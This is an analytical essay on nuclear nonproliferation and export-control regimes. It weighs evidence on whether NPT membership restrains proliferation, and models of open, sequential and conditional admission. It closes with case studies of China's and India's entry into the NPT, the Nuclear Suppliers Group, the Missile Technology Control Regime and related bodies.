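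Fuhrmann and Lupu studied country-years (one country in one year) from 1970 to 2000 and used matching to address selection. They first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. They then paired country-years that were similar on this and other measures but differed in whether the country had joined. If two countries were equally likely to join and only one did, the difference in their later behaviour is better evidence about the treaty's effect than a comparison of, say, Senegal with Pakistan.

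CSIS reports the result as an annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons of 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. The rate outside is nearly six times as high. Over ten years, if the rates stayed constant and each year were independent of the last, the chance of pursuing weapons at least once would be:

- outside the treaty: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)^10, or about 50 percent
- inside the treaty: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)^10, or about 11 percent

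Those assumptions are doubtful. A weapons programme lasts for years, so a state that pursues the bomb this year is much more likely than others to pursue it next year. The risk also varies widely between states. Suppose that one outsider in ten had a 66.5 percent chance of pursuing the bomb each year and the other nine had none. The average would still be 6.65 percent, but after ten years only about one state in ten would have pursued the bomb, instead of half. Threats and leaders also change. The ten-year figures illustrate the size of the annual gap and are not forecasts for particular countries.

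Many treaty members missed the deadline for accepting safeguards. Kaplow found that only 55 percent had a comprehensive agreement in force as late as 1995, and 87 percent by 2010. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate therefore averages over members that had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material and members that had only signed the treaty. If inspection is the main restraint on members, the effect of joining today could be larger than that estimate.

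Matching can account only for what researchers can measure, and a government's real intentions are hard to measure because it may be hiding them. The study would overstate the treaty's effect if governments with no interest in weapons were more likely to join for unmeasured reasons, and understate it if some governments joined as cover for a programme. Fuhrmann and Lupu report that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can fully separate the treaty's effect from the motives for joining it.

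Secrecy also affects the count of weapons programmes. Historians disagree about when some began and ended, and a programme that nobody discovered appears in the data as compliance. The count for treaty members is only nine, so a decision about one country can change it noticeably. Kaplow, for instance, added Libya to an earlier list of states that had sought the bomb, with dates from 1970 to 2003.

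It seems more likely than not that the NPT held back some states that would otherwise have pursued weapons. The checks did not change the direction of the finding, which also fits cases such as South Korea's. The estimate of a sixfold gap is much less certain.

### How one member's breach affects the others

Kaplow argues that members of an arms control treaty watch one another when deciding whether to comply. Each will give up the weapon only if enough others do, and some require more others to do so than others. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments in 1962 on what terms they would renounce nuclear weapons, most of the 62 that replied wanted their neighbours to do the same. A government can't see everything its neighbours are doing, so it judges from the treaty's record. News of cheating lowers its estimate of how many others are complying, and if the estimate falls below the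 level it requires, it may start to cheat as well.

Japan's behaviour roughly fits this account. After China's first nuclear test, while governments were negotiating the NPT, secret Japanese commissions studied whether to build a bomb. Officials also warned the United States that more tests by India or others could push Japan towards one. A Japanese defence study of 1994–1995 rejected nuclear weapons and listed damage to the nonproliferation regime among their drawbacks. By then South Africa had dismantled its bombs and dozens of states were joining the treaty. But the Cold War had also just ended, so the treaty's improving record was only one of several reasons for Japan to feel safer.

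Kaplow tested the idea on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. He measured the treaty's record by the change in the number of violators over the previous three years. Members were more likely to have a weapons programme when the record was worsening, after allowing for wealth, nuclear assistance, recent wars, rivals with nuclear programmes, alliances and type of government. His coefficient implies that each additional violator in the three-year change was associated with nearly double the odds of a programme.

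For most members, those odds were so low that doubling them made little difference. The effect was concentrated among states that already resembled past violators. Their probability of pursuing weapons was about 25 percentage points higher when the record was slightly worsening than when it was slightly improving. The record also mattered only when at least a quarter of members had accepted robust inspection. This makes sense because a lack of reported violations isn't reassuring without inspections that could detect them.

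Fear of a neighbour could produce a similar pattern even if the treaty had no effect. If North Korea builds a bomb, South Korea may want one for its own protection, whatever it thinks of the NPT. Kaplow tested this by counting only violations outside a state's own region, and the association held. Excluding the region also fixes a problem with the main count of violators. As he defines it, that count appears to include the state whose behaviour he is explaining, so a government that starts a programme worsens the record to which it is supposedly reacting. He also repeated the analysis on the assumption that some states did not learn of others' programmes for the first five years, with much the same result.

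More surprisingly, he found that members were about 10 points less likely than non-members to pursue weapons when the record was improving, but more than 25 points more likely when it was worsening. The problem with the count is harder to dismiss here, because a member's own programme worsens the record and a non-member's does not. If the finding is sound, however, the effect of joining depends on how other states are behaving. In *Compliance*, a chapter of his book on the nonproliferation regime, Kaplow (2022) again presents the record as a key influence on members' decisions.

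Admission decisions can affect existing members. A country that joins and then runs a weapons programme violates the treaty and gives every wavering member a reason to doubt the bargain, whereas the same programme in a country that never joined is not a violation. Members have to weigh the possible gain from restraining a doubtful candidate against that risk, which is greatest when several members are wavering at once.

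### From the effect of joining to the choice of entry rule

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of joining would not show why membership has that effect. Treaty officials and power companies might have talked their leaders out of a programme, as the argument about defenders at home predicts, or leaders might have feared that inspectors would catch them. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* puts most weight on inspection. It notes that IAEA inspections helped to expose North Korea's and Iran's activities, and that other governments could then respond with sanctions or threats. It also concedes that deterrence is hard to prove, because a programme that never started leaves no trace. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, a 2026 article, likewise argues that the usual focus on punishment is too narrow.

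If domestic officials are the ones who restrain a state, a regime has to admit that state, or at least make it a serious candidate, to get the benefit. If inspectors restrain it, membership may be unnecessary. Before the NPT, suppliers often required inspection of particular plants as a condition of sale, and a regime could offer an outsider similar terms without giving it a vote.

The studies provide even less evidence on how strict an entry rule should be. Any state may join the NPT, so the data include no government that had to prove itself before joining. Under a stricter rule, some reluctant joiners might have reformed sooner to get in. Others might have stayed outside, where Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate suggests the risk of proliferation is greater. Article VIII is the closest example of conditional entry, but there is no open version to compare it with.

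A stricter entry rule would also tend to raise the compliance rate among members even if it restrained nobody, because it would keep out governments whose compliance was doubtful. A fair comparison of entry rules would have to count the weapons programmes of states left outside as well as those of members.

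## The argument for admitting members only when they are ready

Members of a control regime can have two reasons for making a candidate wait. The first is to protect the rules, because a reluctant state that joins early may vote for weaker rules or block stronger ones. This reason can apply even if the state never changes. The second is to encourage reform, because a state that wants to join may change its conduct to get in. Waiting has this effect only if the state wants membership enough to reform for it.

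### How a reluctant member weakens a common rule

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the case for protecting the rules in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). The article asks how strict the admission standard should be, how fast and in what order to admit states, and how expansion affects cooperation, whereas most earlier work had asked why governments want multilateral bodies at all. Many such bodies start with far fewer members than their founders eventually hope to have, and the article argues that this can be a rational choice.

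In the model, all members of the treaty follow the same rule, and changing it takes a two-thirds vote. Each state has an ideal level, meaning how strict it would like the rule to be. The states are ranked by willingness, with the most willing as number 1.

If all 31 states join a treaty at the start, changing its rule takes a two-thirds majority, or 21 votes. If the rule is set at the 10th state's ideal level, the 21 states behind it in the line want a looser rule and have the votes to get one. If it is set at the 22nd state's level, the 21 states ahead of it want a stricter rule and can get one. From the 11th state's level to the 21st's, neither side has 21 votes, so the rule cannot be overturned. The expected result is near the middle of this range, at about the 16th state's level.

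Suppose every state gradually becomes more willing, perhaps because the danger is more obvious. The rule stays the same at first, because fewer than 21 states want a stricter one. It can change only when a 21st state wants that too, and from then on it tightens no faster than that state wants. The treaty becomes stricter over time, but its rule, which started in the middle of what members wanted, ends up at the least ambitious end of the range.

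### Starting with the most willing states

Sequential admission is meant to avoid that drift. Suppose the five most willing states create the treaty and set the rule at the level the middle state of the five prefers. Other states join once they accept that rule, so they add no votes for loosening it.

Late in the process, members may begin to admit states that would still prefer something looser. Assume the worst case, in which every entrant is less willing than all five founders and nobody's preferences change:

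| Members | Votes needed for a change | Members who want a looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 |

The rule survives until the ninth member enters. It then moves only to the fourth state's level, because just five members want to go further. (This assumes that the fourth state, whose vote the others need, holds out for its own ideal.)

If admissions continue in the same way, the rule loosens by one place for every three further entrants. Once all 31 states have joined, it is at the 11th state's level, whereas a treaty that began with the same 31 states would probably have settled near the 16th state's. The two-thirds requirement preserves this advantage. Under a simple majority, the rule would follow the middle member, reaching the fifth state's level with nine members and the 16th state's with 31, so starting small would only delay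 the weaker rule. The supplier groups decide by consensus, so late entrants can't loosen a rule while any founder objects, but any late entrant can block a stricter one.

In the model, the founders know how willing each candidate is. In practice, a government that wants the benefits of membership has a strong incentive to exaggerate its willingness. Sequential admission, which is based on willingness, therefore depends on conditional admission, which is based on conduct. A state that has already paid for a licensing office and prosecuted an exporter has given better evidence of its intentions than one that has only declared its support. Conduct is still imperfect evidence, since a government could behave well only until the vote on its admission.

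A small group can also include unwilling states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven members and soon became deadlocked. According to Verdier, the United States, Canada and Australia, which had a near-monopoly on uranium, fell out with France, Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, which were ready to sell plants for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. The group did not meet for thirteen years and left its control list unchanged, although the technology had advanced. Its members expanded the list in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme had persuaded France and Germany to agree. This is consistent with the model, which depends on members' preferences and not on their number as such. But founders who choose the leading suppliers will not always be choosing the states that most want restraint.

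### From the model to real treaties

The model is difficult to check by comparing treaties that started small with treaties that started large. An agreement that has grown and added protocols over decades may look deeper than one whose members settled everything at the first conference, even if both changed behaviour equally.

Selection is a more serious problem, because founders choose the design. A few governments that already agree on a demanding rule have good reason to start on their own, while diplomats who expect to achieve little may as well invite everybody. Bodies that grew sequentially would then tend to have deeper agreements even if the order of admission had no effect. The theory is also about bodies that end up large, so a small group that stayed small or fell apart is not evidence against it. But a founder choosing between the designs has to consider those outcomes.

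The model fits pollution better than weapons. A sea gets cleaner when five countries stop polluting it, even if a sixth continues, but countries that renounce a weapon while another builds it may be in more danger than before. The states least willing to join are often the ones whose weapons the members fear. Since many governments will renounce a weapon only if their neighbours do, a regime that leaves out reluctant states may also lose some that were willing to join.

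### Letting members make different commitments

The model also requires every member to follow the same rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the supposed conflict between wide membership and demanding rules comes from this assumption. He begins with eleven states that pollute a shared body of water. If all of them join and vote by simple majority, they adopt the rule that the sixth-cleanest state prefers. If only the five cleanest join, they adopt the rule that the third-cleanest prefers.

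The smaller treaty can achieve less despite its stricter rule, because six states remain outside it. Suppose that without a treaty the eleven states emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 units, or 66 in all, and that each treaty caps what a member may emit. The five-state treaty has a ceiling of 3 and cuts the total by only 3 units, since just two of its members emit more than that. The eleven-state treaty has a ceiling of 6 and cuts the total by 15. But the states that emit the most would have to accept a limit they had voted against. Gilligan points out that a legislative district that loses a vote must accept the result, while a government can refuse to sign a treaty, or sign and cheat.

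His own model replaces the vote with bargaining and gives each state its own limit. One state proposes a treaty, the others accept or reject it, and members punish a cheat by returning to their old policies for a time. In his main example, four states would each emit 1 unit if left alone and a fifth would emit 2. He compares a treaty among all five with one that leaves out the fifth:

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with state 5 |
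|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, which proposes | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

State 5 gets easy terms and cuts its emissions by only a third, but its entry leads states 2, 3 and 4 to cut more than they would without it. They gain so much from the fall in state 5's pollution that they are better off even with tougher limits, and state 1 takes advantage of this when it drafts the proposal. Relaxing their limits would not attract state 5, which wants its own emissions high and everyone else's low.

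State 5 would still be better off outside, enjoying the cleaner water at no cost. It signs only because no treaty in the model takes effect until every invited state has accepted, which Gilligan acknowledges is a limitation. The NPT entered into force without India, Israel or Pakistan, so they could stay out and still benefit from whatever safety other countries' restraint gave them.

Control regimes also have less room than pollution treaties for members to make different commitments. A small emissions cut by a reluctant state is worth having, but if eleven suppliers refuse to sell a machine for enriching uranium and a twelfth is allowed to sell it, the buyer goes to the twelfth, and the others' restraint achieves little. A supplier group therefore needs a common list, which brings back the conflict between breadth and depth. Members' commitments can still differ in some ways, such as the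 timetable for destroying a stockpile or the amount of inspection. The NSG made a compromise of this kind in 1993, when it created a position for countries that had accepted one set of guidelines but not the other.

The European Union shows both possibilities. Its single external tariff forced some members to raise their duties on frozen chicken and started a trade dispute with the United States. When members planned a single currency, they argued over whether a "hard core" should adopt it first. Where members could recognise one another's standards without making them identical, cooperation deepened even as more countries joined. Gilligan's other main example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization. He finds no sign that its founders kept any country out for being too protectionist. India, which had some of the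 highest trade barriers in the world, was an early member.

### Whether the trade regime weakened as it grew

A regime that starts out broad and deep can still lose depth as it expands. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a draft paper by Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), tests whether this happened in the GATT and the WTO. Both bodies have operated by consensus, so each new member could hold up new rules, and under the GATT a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. The paper measures depth by how much more two countries traded when both were members, controlling for lasting features of each pair and for each country's circumstances in each year.

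By the paper's main method, joint membership of the GATT raised trade by about a fifth when the organisation had ten effective members. The effect shrank as others joined, and was no longer distinguishable from zero by the mid-1960s, when there were about 60. The WTO's effect was also largest at the start, with 98 effective members in 1995, and had faded by about 2005, when there were about 148. Smaller preferential trade agreements had a much larger average effect than the GATT or the WTO.

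These results depend partly on the statistical method. Bearce and colleagues also used a method that keeps pairs of countries that trade little or nothing in the data, and found the same decline for the WTO but no effect of the GATT at any size. Earlier studies comparing different agreements had mostly found little support for a trade-off.

Membership grew almost every year, so even with the controls, anything else that gradually reduced the value of belonging would look like an effect of size. The GATT's founders made the easiest tariff cuts first, and later rounds achieved less. Countries outside the GATT may also have lowered their barriers, which would narrow the gap between members and non-members. The trade evidence makes it plausible that a consensus body becomes less effective as it expands, but it only weakly supports the claim that slower admission would have prevented this.

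### Treaty terms, side payments and exclusion

Founders can also keep the rule unchanged and offer each reluctant state its own inducements to accept it. In Verdier's model of the NPT, a group of nuclear powers induces all other states to forgo nuclear weapons. States with dangerous rivals need larger inducements because they give up more by agreeing. A treaty offers every state the same terms, so terms generous enough for the most reluctant state give the others more than they need. Separate deals avoid this excess, but someone has to negotiate each one.

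Suppose five states would need rewards worth 1, 1, 2, 3 and 12 to renounce the weapon. A treaty that attracts all five on equal terms must give each of them 12, for a total cost of 60. Five separate deals would cost 19 but require five negotiations. The founders might instead write a treaty worth 2 to each member, which is enough for three of the states, and add a side payment of 1 for the fourth. That would cost 9, with one treaty and one side deal to negotiate. They would pursue the fifth state only if its restraint were worth more to them than 12 plus the trouble of another negotiation.

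Verdier sees this three-part pattern in the NPT. States with little to give up joined on the treaty's own terms. Others, such as Norway, also needed a superpower's protection. Norway ruled out the bomb as a member of NATO, while neutral Sweden kept a weapons programme until 1972. India and a few others would have given up so much by joining that the nuclear powers did not meet their demands. India wanted the nuclear powers to disarm, but in Verdier's view serious disarmament would have undermined the protection that kept other states from building weapons. The regime punished such outsiders, though unevenly, by restricting their access to nuclear material and technology.

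He tested the model on the dates at which countries ratified the treaty. In any given year, a country in a long-running military rivalry with a neighbour was 41 percent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A superpower's formal defence guarantee made ratification 71 percent more likely, except in Latin America. Members of the Rio Pact with the United States ratified more slowly there, and he can't explain why. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, also took longer to ratify.

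States ratified the NPT at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. Verdier links this to the quarrel among the nuclear suppliers, which made it easier to buy technology without joining. Those years also largely coincide with the last part of the Cold War, and he can't separate the two explanations with his data. A more basic problem is that he counts every country that had not ratified as excluded. Any state could join the NPT, so the countries outside it had chosen not to. His results show which states are hard to recruit, but they can't show how a regime would fare if it turned willing applicants away.

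The model is most useful for its account of what a regime needs once it has recruited a reluctant state. Let g be what the state would gain from the bomb after paying for it, d the punishment for staying outside, and q the chance that cheating goes undetected. The smallest reward and penalty that keep the state honest are then:

- reward for complying = g − d
- penalty for cheating = g × q/(1 − q) + d

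If g is 10, d is 4 and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the reward must be 6 and the penalty 14. For a state that would gain 20 from the bomb, the reward must be 16 and the penalty 24. If inspectors catch only one cheat in five, the penalty must be 44 even for the first state. Punishing outsiders more harshly lets the founders offer smaller rewards, but it also brings in states that join only to escape punishment, so the penalty for cheating has to rise. A regime with weak inspections therefore has reason to be careful about whom it admits, and this doesn't depend on how the members vote.

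Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, extend the argument to other fields, including climate change and human rights. They conclude that the obligations all members share will usually be shallow. Founders can get deeper commitments at lower cost by adding individual deals or by leaving out the states that would cost most to include. Founders that can afford side payments therefore have options besides a low entry standard or a long wait.

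### Membership as a reward for reform

In the model of sequential admission, states become more willing for reasons unrelated to the entry rule, and the members wait for this to happen. Many supporters of conditional admission also think that the prospect of entry can itself produce reform.

In *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, Kelley (2004) studied how European institutions influenced the treatment of ethnic minorities in four Baltic and East European countries during the 1990s. She compared membership conditionality, in which an institution makes entry depend on a change of policy, with efforts to persuade and socialise governments. She used case studies, statistics and counterfactual analysis, which considers what would probably have happened without outside pressure. She found that conditionality motivated most of the changes in behaviour, while persuasion often helped to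 shape them.

This counts against open admission when it relies on contact and example alone to persuade governments. It is weaker evidence against the claim that membership creates defenders of compliance, because a government that receives visiting officials does not yet have the offices and budgets that come with joining. Kelley's findings also suggest that the two methods work best together, since a candidate that has decided to reform still has to learn what a good law looks like.

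Europe in the 1990s was a favourable place for conditionality because European institutions had a great deal to offer poorer neighbours. Anyone could also read a new law on minorities, whereas governments can hide a weapons programme. The European Union did not admit the first of these neighbours until 2004, so the evidence from the 1990s can't show whether governments kept their promises after joining. Many governments also lifted their currency restrictions before accepting the IMF's Article VIII, though it is hard to tell how many did so in order to sign.

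A candidate has reason to reform if p × V is greater than R, where V is the value of membership, p is the chance that reform will get it in, and R is the burden of reforming. If V is 10 and R is 4, a candidate will reform if it expects members to admit half of those who qualify, because half of 10 is more than 4, but not if it expects them to admit only one in three. So when members use a veto for unrelated political reasons, they weaken the incentive to reform for every candidate that is watching.

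Even when the reward is guaranteed, the strictest standard may not produce the most reform. Suppose again that membership is worth 10 to a candidate, and that the burden of reform is 3 for modest changes, 6 for substantial ones and 12 for complete ones. The candidate would make substantial changes if members required them, but if members insisted on complete reform, it would rather stay outside and change nothing. That result may satisfy members who care only about protecting the rules, but it should not satisfy those who are worried about what the candidate does with its technology.

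The same entry conditions can both screen out unsuitable states and encourage candidates to reform. Before adopting the euro, countries had to meet limits on inflation and government deficits. Gilligan suggests that these limits may have been meant to keep out governments prone to inflation, but they also gave every candidate a target to work towards. They could do both because governments were willing to make sacrifices to join the single currency. Most control regimes offer less. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, gives its members no right to one another's technology. A state with a profitable missile industry may well decide that membership is not worth the lost sales.

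## China and India at the door of the supplier groups

China and India have each applied to some regimes that any state may join and to others whose members decide whom to admit. Both have joined some and been left out of others.

| Regime | Who decides on entry | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | The candidate | Joined 1992 | Never joined |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The candidate | Joined 1997 | Joined 1997 |
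| Nuclear Suppliers Group | The members | Joined 2004 | Applied 2016, not admitted |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | The members | Applied 2004, not admitted | Joined 2016 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | The members | Not a member | Joined 2017 |
| Australia Group | The members | Not a member | Joined 2018 |

Two countries are too few to settle how membership rules affect compliance, and other governments seek good relations with both for reasons unrelated to arms control. But comparing one country's conduct under different entry rules avoids some of the problems of comparing different countries.

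The two designs lead to different expectations about China:

- **Open admission:** nuclear exports should become more restrained after 1992, as treaty officials gain influence, while missile exports should change less because China is outside the missile regime.
- **Conditional admission:** China should reform while other governments are withholding something it wants, and lose interest in reform once it has been given it.

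### China's nuclear exports after it joined the NPT

In the early 1980s, Chinese companies sold nuclear equipment without safeguards to countries in Latin America, Africa and South Asia that might want a bomb. China also directly helped Pakistan's weapons programme. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) traces what changed over the next twenty years, using Chinese documents and interviews with Chinese officials. By the early 2000s, China made few nuclear exports, and these were dual-use goods sent to places under safeguards. Its missile exports had narrowed to dual-use goods and assistance for a few countries, but they still substantially helped the missile programmes of Pakistan and Iran.

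The exports covered by a treaty China had joined improved more than the others, which suggests that open admission worked, though the timing supports this less well. After China joined the NPT, its nuclear companies kept pursuing deals with Iran, Algeria and Pakistan. One sold Pakistan ring magnets for uranium enrichment centrifuges at a plant without safeguards. After the sale came to light in 1996, China promised not to assist such plants, but it had no proper licensing system for nuclear exports until September 1997, more than five years after joining the treaty.

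Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the NPT doesn't oblige members to pass export control regulations. China relied on a general trade law from 1984 and on unpublished internal rules, which had no penalties and left out dual-use nuclear goods. The agency responsible for safeguards was subordinate to the state nuclear corporation, whose job was to earn money from exports. Medeiros notes that the same person often held a senior post in both and carried a separate business card for each. Joining the treaty did not by itself give China an independent official to enforce its obligation.

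### Where China's arms control officials came from

China acquired a large community of arms control specialists, which began to grow a decade before the country joined the NPT. In 1980 China took a seat at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, and needed people who could respond to other governments' proposals. The Foreign Ministry set up a disarmament division with five officials in 1982. The next year it created the post of disarmament ambassador. The first ambassador, Qian Jiadong, had no experience in arms control, but senior leaders trusted him.

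By the mid-1990s, the fifteen diplomats handling these issues could no longer keep up. In autumn 1997 the ministry replaced their division with a full department of about forty, while cutting staff elsewhere. By then, the armed forces, the weapons laboratories and several universities had formed their own arms control groups. During negotiations on a nuclear test ban treaty, officials from the ministry, the armed forces and the nuclear weapons laboratories spent more than two years working out a common position.

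Foreigners trained many of these people. Stanford University had hosted more than twenty Chinese specialists by 2000, and almost fifty young scientists had attended summer meetings run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign and research group. Several went on to head research programmes in China. Medeiros, citing work by the political scientists Alastair Iain Johnston and Paul Evans, reports that the American physicist Richard Garwin apparently helped persuade a Chinese nuclear weapons institute to support joining the NPT.

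This is good evidence that international contact can create a domestic constituency, but the contact came mostly from negotiations and exchanges. A seat at the Conference on Disarmament doesn't oblige a government to give anything up. If some of the specialists helped bring China into the NPT, China's membership can't have created them. A supplier group could encourage such specialists by training them and inviting them to meetings, without giving their government a vote.

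Expertise in arms control did not always lead to restraint. In 1991 a group of Chinese aerospace exporters formed a research network that published a journal on foreign arms markets. The journal also covered the missile regime's restrictions, and Medeiros judges that much of this work was meant to find out how much the industry could still sell. Sha Zukang, who had worked in the disarmament division in the 1980s, became China's leading arms control diplomat. His career gave him a stake in arms control, but he used his skills for whatever his government wanted, and he went on to lead its campaign against American missile defences. China also used its seat at the Conference on Disarmament to hold up other business until the United States agreed to negotiate on weapons in space.

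Medeiros thinks the capacity of Chinese institutions mattered less than whether officials accepted that a particular kind of export was dangerous and what China wanted from its foreign relations. Better institutions made China more able to comply but not necessarily more willing. He thinks the specialists also gradually made China more willing, by explaining how nuclear restraint served its own security. They had much less success with missiles, where they faced an industry that wanted to sell and leaders who saw little harm in it.

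### The bargain of 1997

The largest change in China's nuclear export policy came from a negotiation with the United States. The two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but it was still dormant ten years later because no American president had been willing to give Congress the necessary assurances about China's conduct. When both sides became interested in reviving it, Washington set four conditions. China had to:

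1. end assistance to Pakistan's unsafeguarded plants and nuclear explosive work;
2. join a multilateral export control body;
3. set up effective controls on nuclear and dual-use exports;
4. curtail its nuclear cooperation with Iran, even though Iran's plants were under safeguards.

China met all four between May and October 1997, except for the rules on dual-use nuclear goods, which it promised to issue by a fixed date and issued in June 1998. It adopted a control list identical to that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it joined seven years later. New regulations required licences, gave the Foreign Ministry a role in reviewing exports and introduced criminal penalties. China also joined the Zangger Committee, the older group of nuclear exporters.

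The hardest condition concerned nuclear trade with Iran, which China regarded as legitimate and the NPT allowed. China nevertheless cancelled the sale of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant, and promised no new nuclear cooperation with Iran after it finished two minor projects. According to American intelligence reports, China was still keeping this promise in 2001.

NPT membership can't account for a concession that went beyond the treaty. The United States was in effect running its own conditional scheme, which offered a trade agreement and a better relationship with Washington in return for steps that included joining an export control body. Medeiros concludes from his interviews that China's leaders cared less about the reactors they could buy than about the success of a summit between Presidents Jiang Zemin and Bill Clinton that October. Few control regimes can offer comparable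 rewards.

The NPT still helped the United States, which could present many of its demands as a stricter reading of promises China had already made. Such demands are easier to defend than a demand that a country observe a treaty it has rejected. China's good conduct towards Iran after 1997 also suggests that a government doesn't necessarily return to its old conduct once it has received its reward. However, China still wanted good relations with the United States, so it had not yet received everything it wanted.

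Medeiros concludes that American policy most often sped up or widened changes already under way in China, and less often produced changes that China had resisted, such as the missile promises and the break with Iran. His later book, *Reluctant Restraint*, also gives American diplomacy a "significant and enduring role", according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative. Medeiros worked at an American research centre that trained Chinese diplomats, so he was not an entirely detached observer of the exchanges he describes, but his main conclusion gives more weight to pressure from Washington than to the training.

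Other motives may have led to the same laws. *Putting Reins on the Dragon* (West, 2007) lists nine possible explanations for China's export controls, including access to Western technology, steadier relations with Japan and the United States, protection against terrorists, and a wish to keep military goods from Taiwan. None of these explanations requires a treaty office to restrain a reluctant leader.

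### Missiles and the refusal of 2004

China's promises on missiles came entirely from bargaining with the United States. In the early 1990s Washington pressed China to join the missile regime, but China, under American sanctions, agreed only to follow the regime's original guidelines. It then interpreted them narrowly while its companies continued to export. Few Chinese officials thought that missiles were as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Many also asked why China should stop arming Pakistan while the United States was arming Taiwan.

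The sanctions had some of the effects that supporters of open admission expect from membership. Scientists at the institute that built China's surface-to-surface missiles told Medeiros that sanctions imposed in 1991 had encouraged them to study the missile regime. Their research group later advised the diplomats negotiating with Washington. Punishing a state from outside can therefore also create experts within its industry, though they won't necessarily argue for compliance.

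The best evidence for open admission in China's record is the contrast between its nuclear and missile exports. Over the same years, the same government improved its conduct much more on nuclear exports, where it had joined a treaty, than on missile exports. Yet China had joined the NPT partly because its officials had come to accept the treaty's purpose, and they had not accepted the purpose of the missile regime. Such screening would have produced much the same contrast even if membership had no effect. The dispute over Taiwan also affected missile exports more than nuclear exports.

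In November 2000, China promised to publish missile export regulations as part of a deal in which the United States waived sanctions and agreed to resume licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. China published the regulations in 2002, opened talks with the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2003 and applied to join in 2004. Supporters of conditional admission can cite the regulations as a reform made to gain entry, although China had already promised them in exchange for other benefits. The members did not admit China, mainly because they doubted that its companies had stopped the exports that the new rules prohibited.

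The refusal did not change Chinese companies' behaviour either. The United States was still imposing sanctions on Chinese companies in 2023 and 2024 for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. Membership might have made Beijing supervise them more closely, but it would also have given China a veto over the regime's control list while those companies were under suspicion. The regime has no inspectors, so members would have had to rely on their own intelligence to find out whether China was complying.

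### Reactors for Pakistan

When China applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it met most of the group's published factors for membership. It exported nuclear goods, belonged to the NPT and had used the group's control list for seven years. The members admitted it in 2004. In 1992 they had agreed to supply reactors only to the five nuclear-weapon states or to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. Pakistan does not qualify under this rule because it does not accept safeguards on its military plants.

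Before it joined, China had built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and contracted to build another. Members accepted both as existing commitments. A few years later China agreed to build two more at the same site. It argued that its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them, but the United States and several other members disputed this. China went ahead, and later supplied two larger reactors near Karachi.

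These sales were much less dangerous than the secret help of the 1980s because the IAEA applies safeguards to the reactors, but they still count against the entry test. China's laws and lists showed that the government could control its companies, but the government itself decided to build the reactors, and a test of administrative capacity can't predict what a state will do for a close ally.

Supporters of conditional admission can argue that the members lost their leverage when they let China in, since the group has no penalty for a member that breaks the guidelines. A defender of early entry would answer that China could have sold the same reactors from outside without breaking any promise. Keeping China out would probably not have prevented the sales, but it would have spared the group a dispute over whether a member was violating its rules. Such a dispute matters if, as Kaplow argues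 about the NPT, members judge a regime by how well the others comply.

### Why India adopted export controls

India should have been a difficult case for both open and conditional membership. If membership creates the officials who defend compliance, India, which was outside the NPT and the supplier groups, should have had few of them and weak controls. If the prospect of entry produces reform, India should have improved its controls as entry became likely and made less effort once it had what it wanted.

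After India's 1974 test, the main suppliers restricted its access to nuclear technology for more than thirty years. This may have slowed India's programme and made it more expensive, but it did not persuade India to give up the bomb, and India tested again in 1998. Under the earlier condition, p × V had to exceed R. For India, R meant nuclear disarmament while two rival neighbours kept their weapons, and no supplier group could offer a large enough V.

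Export controls were a much smaller demand. In May 2005, India's parliament passed a law against transfers of technology for weapons of mass destruction. Two months later, India and the United States announced a civil nuclear agreement. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards, continue its moratorium on testing, and follow the guidelines of the nuclear and missile supplier groups. In return, the United States would change its laws and ask the other suppliers to change their rules.

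At least three things could explain the timing of the 2005 law. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 had required every state to adopt such laws. India was already discussing technology and export controls with the United States, so it could also hope for a reward. India also had its own reasons to stop these technologies from spreading, since the most likely beneficiaries included Pakistan and armed groups hostile to India. Indian officials had long cited the country's record of not helping others build the bomb, which is better than China's or Pakistan's.

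Later events help to separate these explanations. In spring 2017 India revised its national control list to align it with the Wassenaar Arrangement's, and the group admitted India that December. India could have protected its security with a differently arranged list, so the prospect of entry best explains the timing of the revision and much of its detail. It is a weaker explanation for India's restraint during the decades when no supplier group would have considered admitting it. The prospect of membership seems to have improved India's laws more than its conduct, which already needed less improvement than China's.

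In cross-country statistics such as Conroy's, a country's score can't show whether its government passed a law to win entry to a supplier group, to obey the Security Council or to protect itself.

India also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had open admission, at the start. It then declared a stockpile of mustard gas that it had previously denied having, and finished destroying it under international inspection in 2009. An entry test based on past honesty might have kept India out. But chemical weapons contributed little to India's security, while joining the NPT would have meant giving up the weapons its leaders valued most. What the two treaties demanded probably explains India's different responses to them better than how they admitted members.

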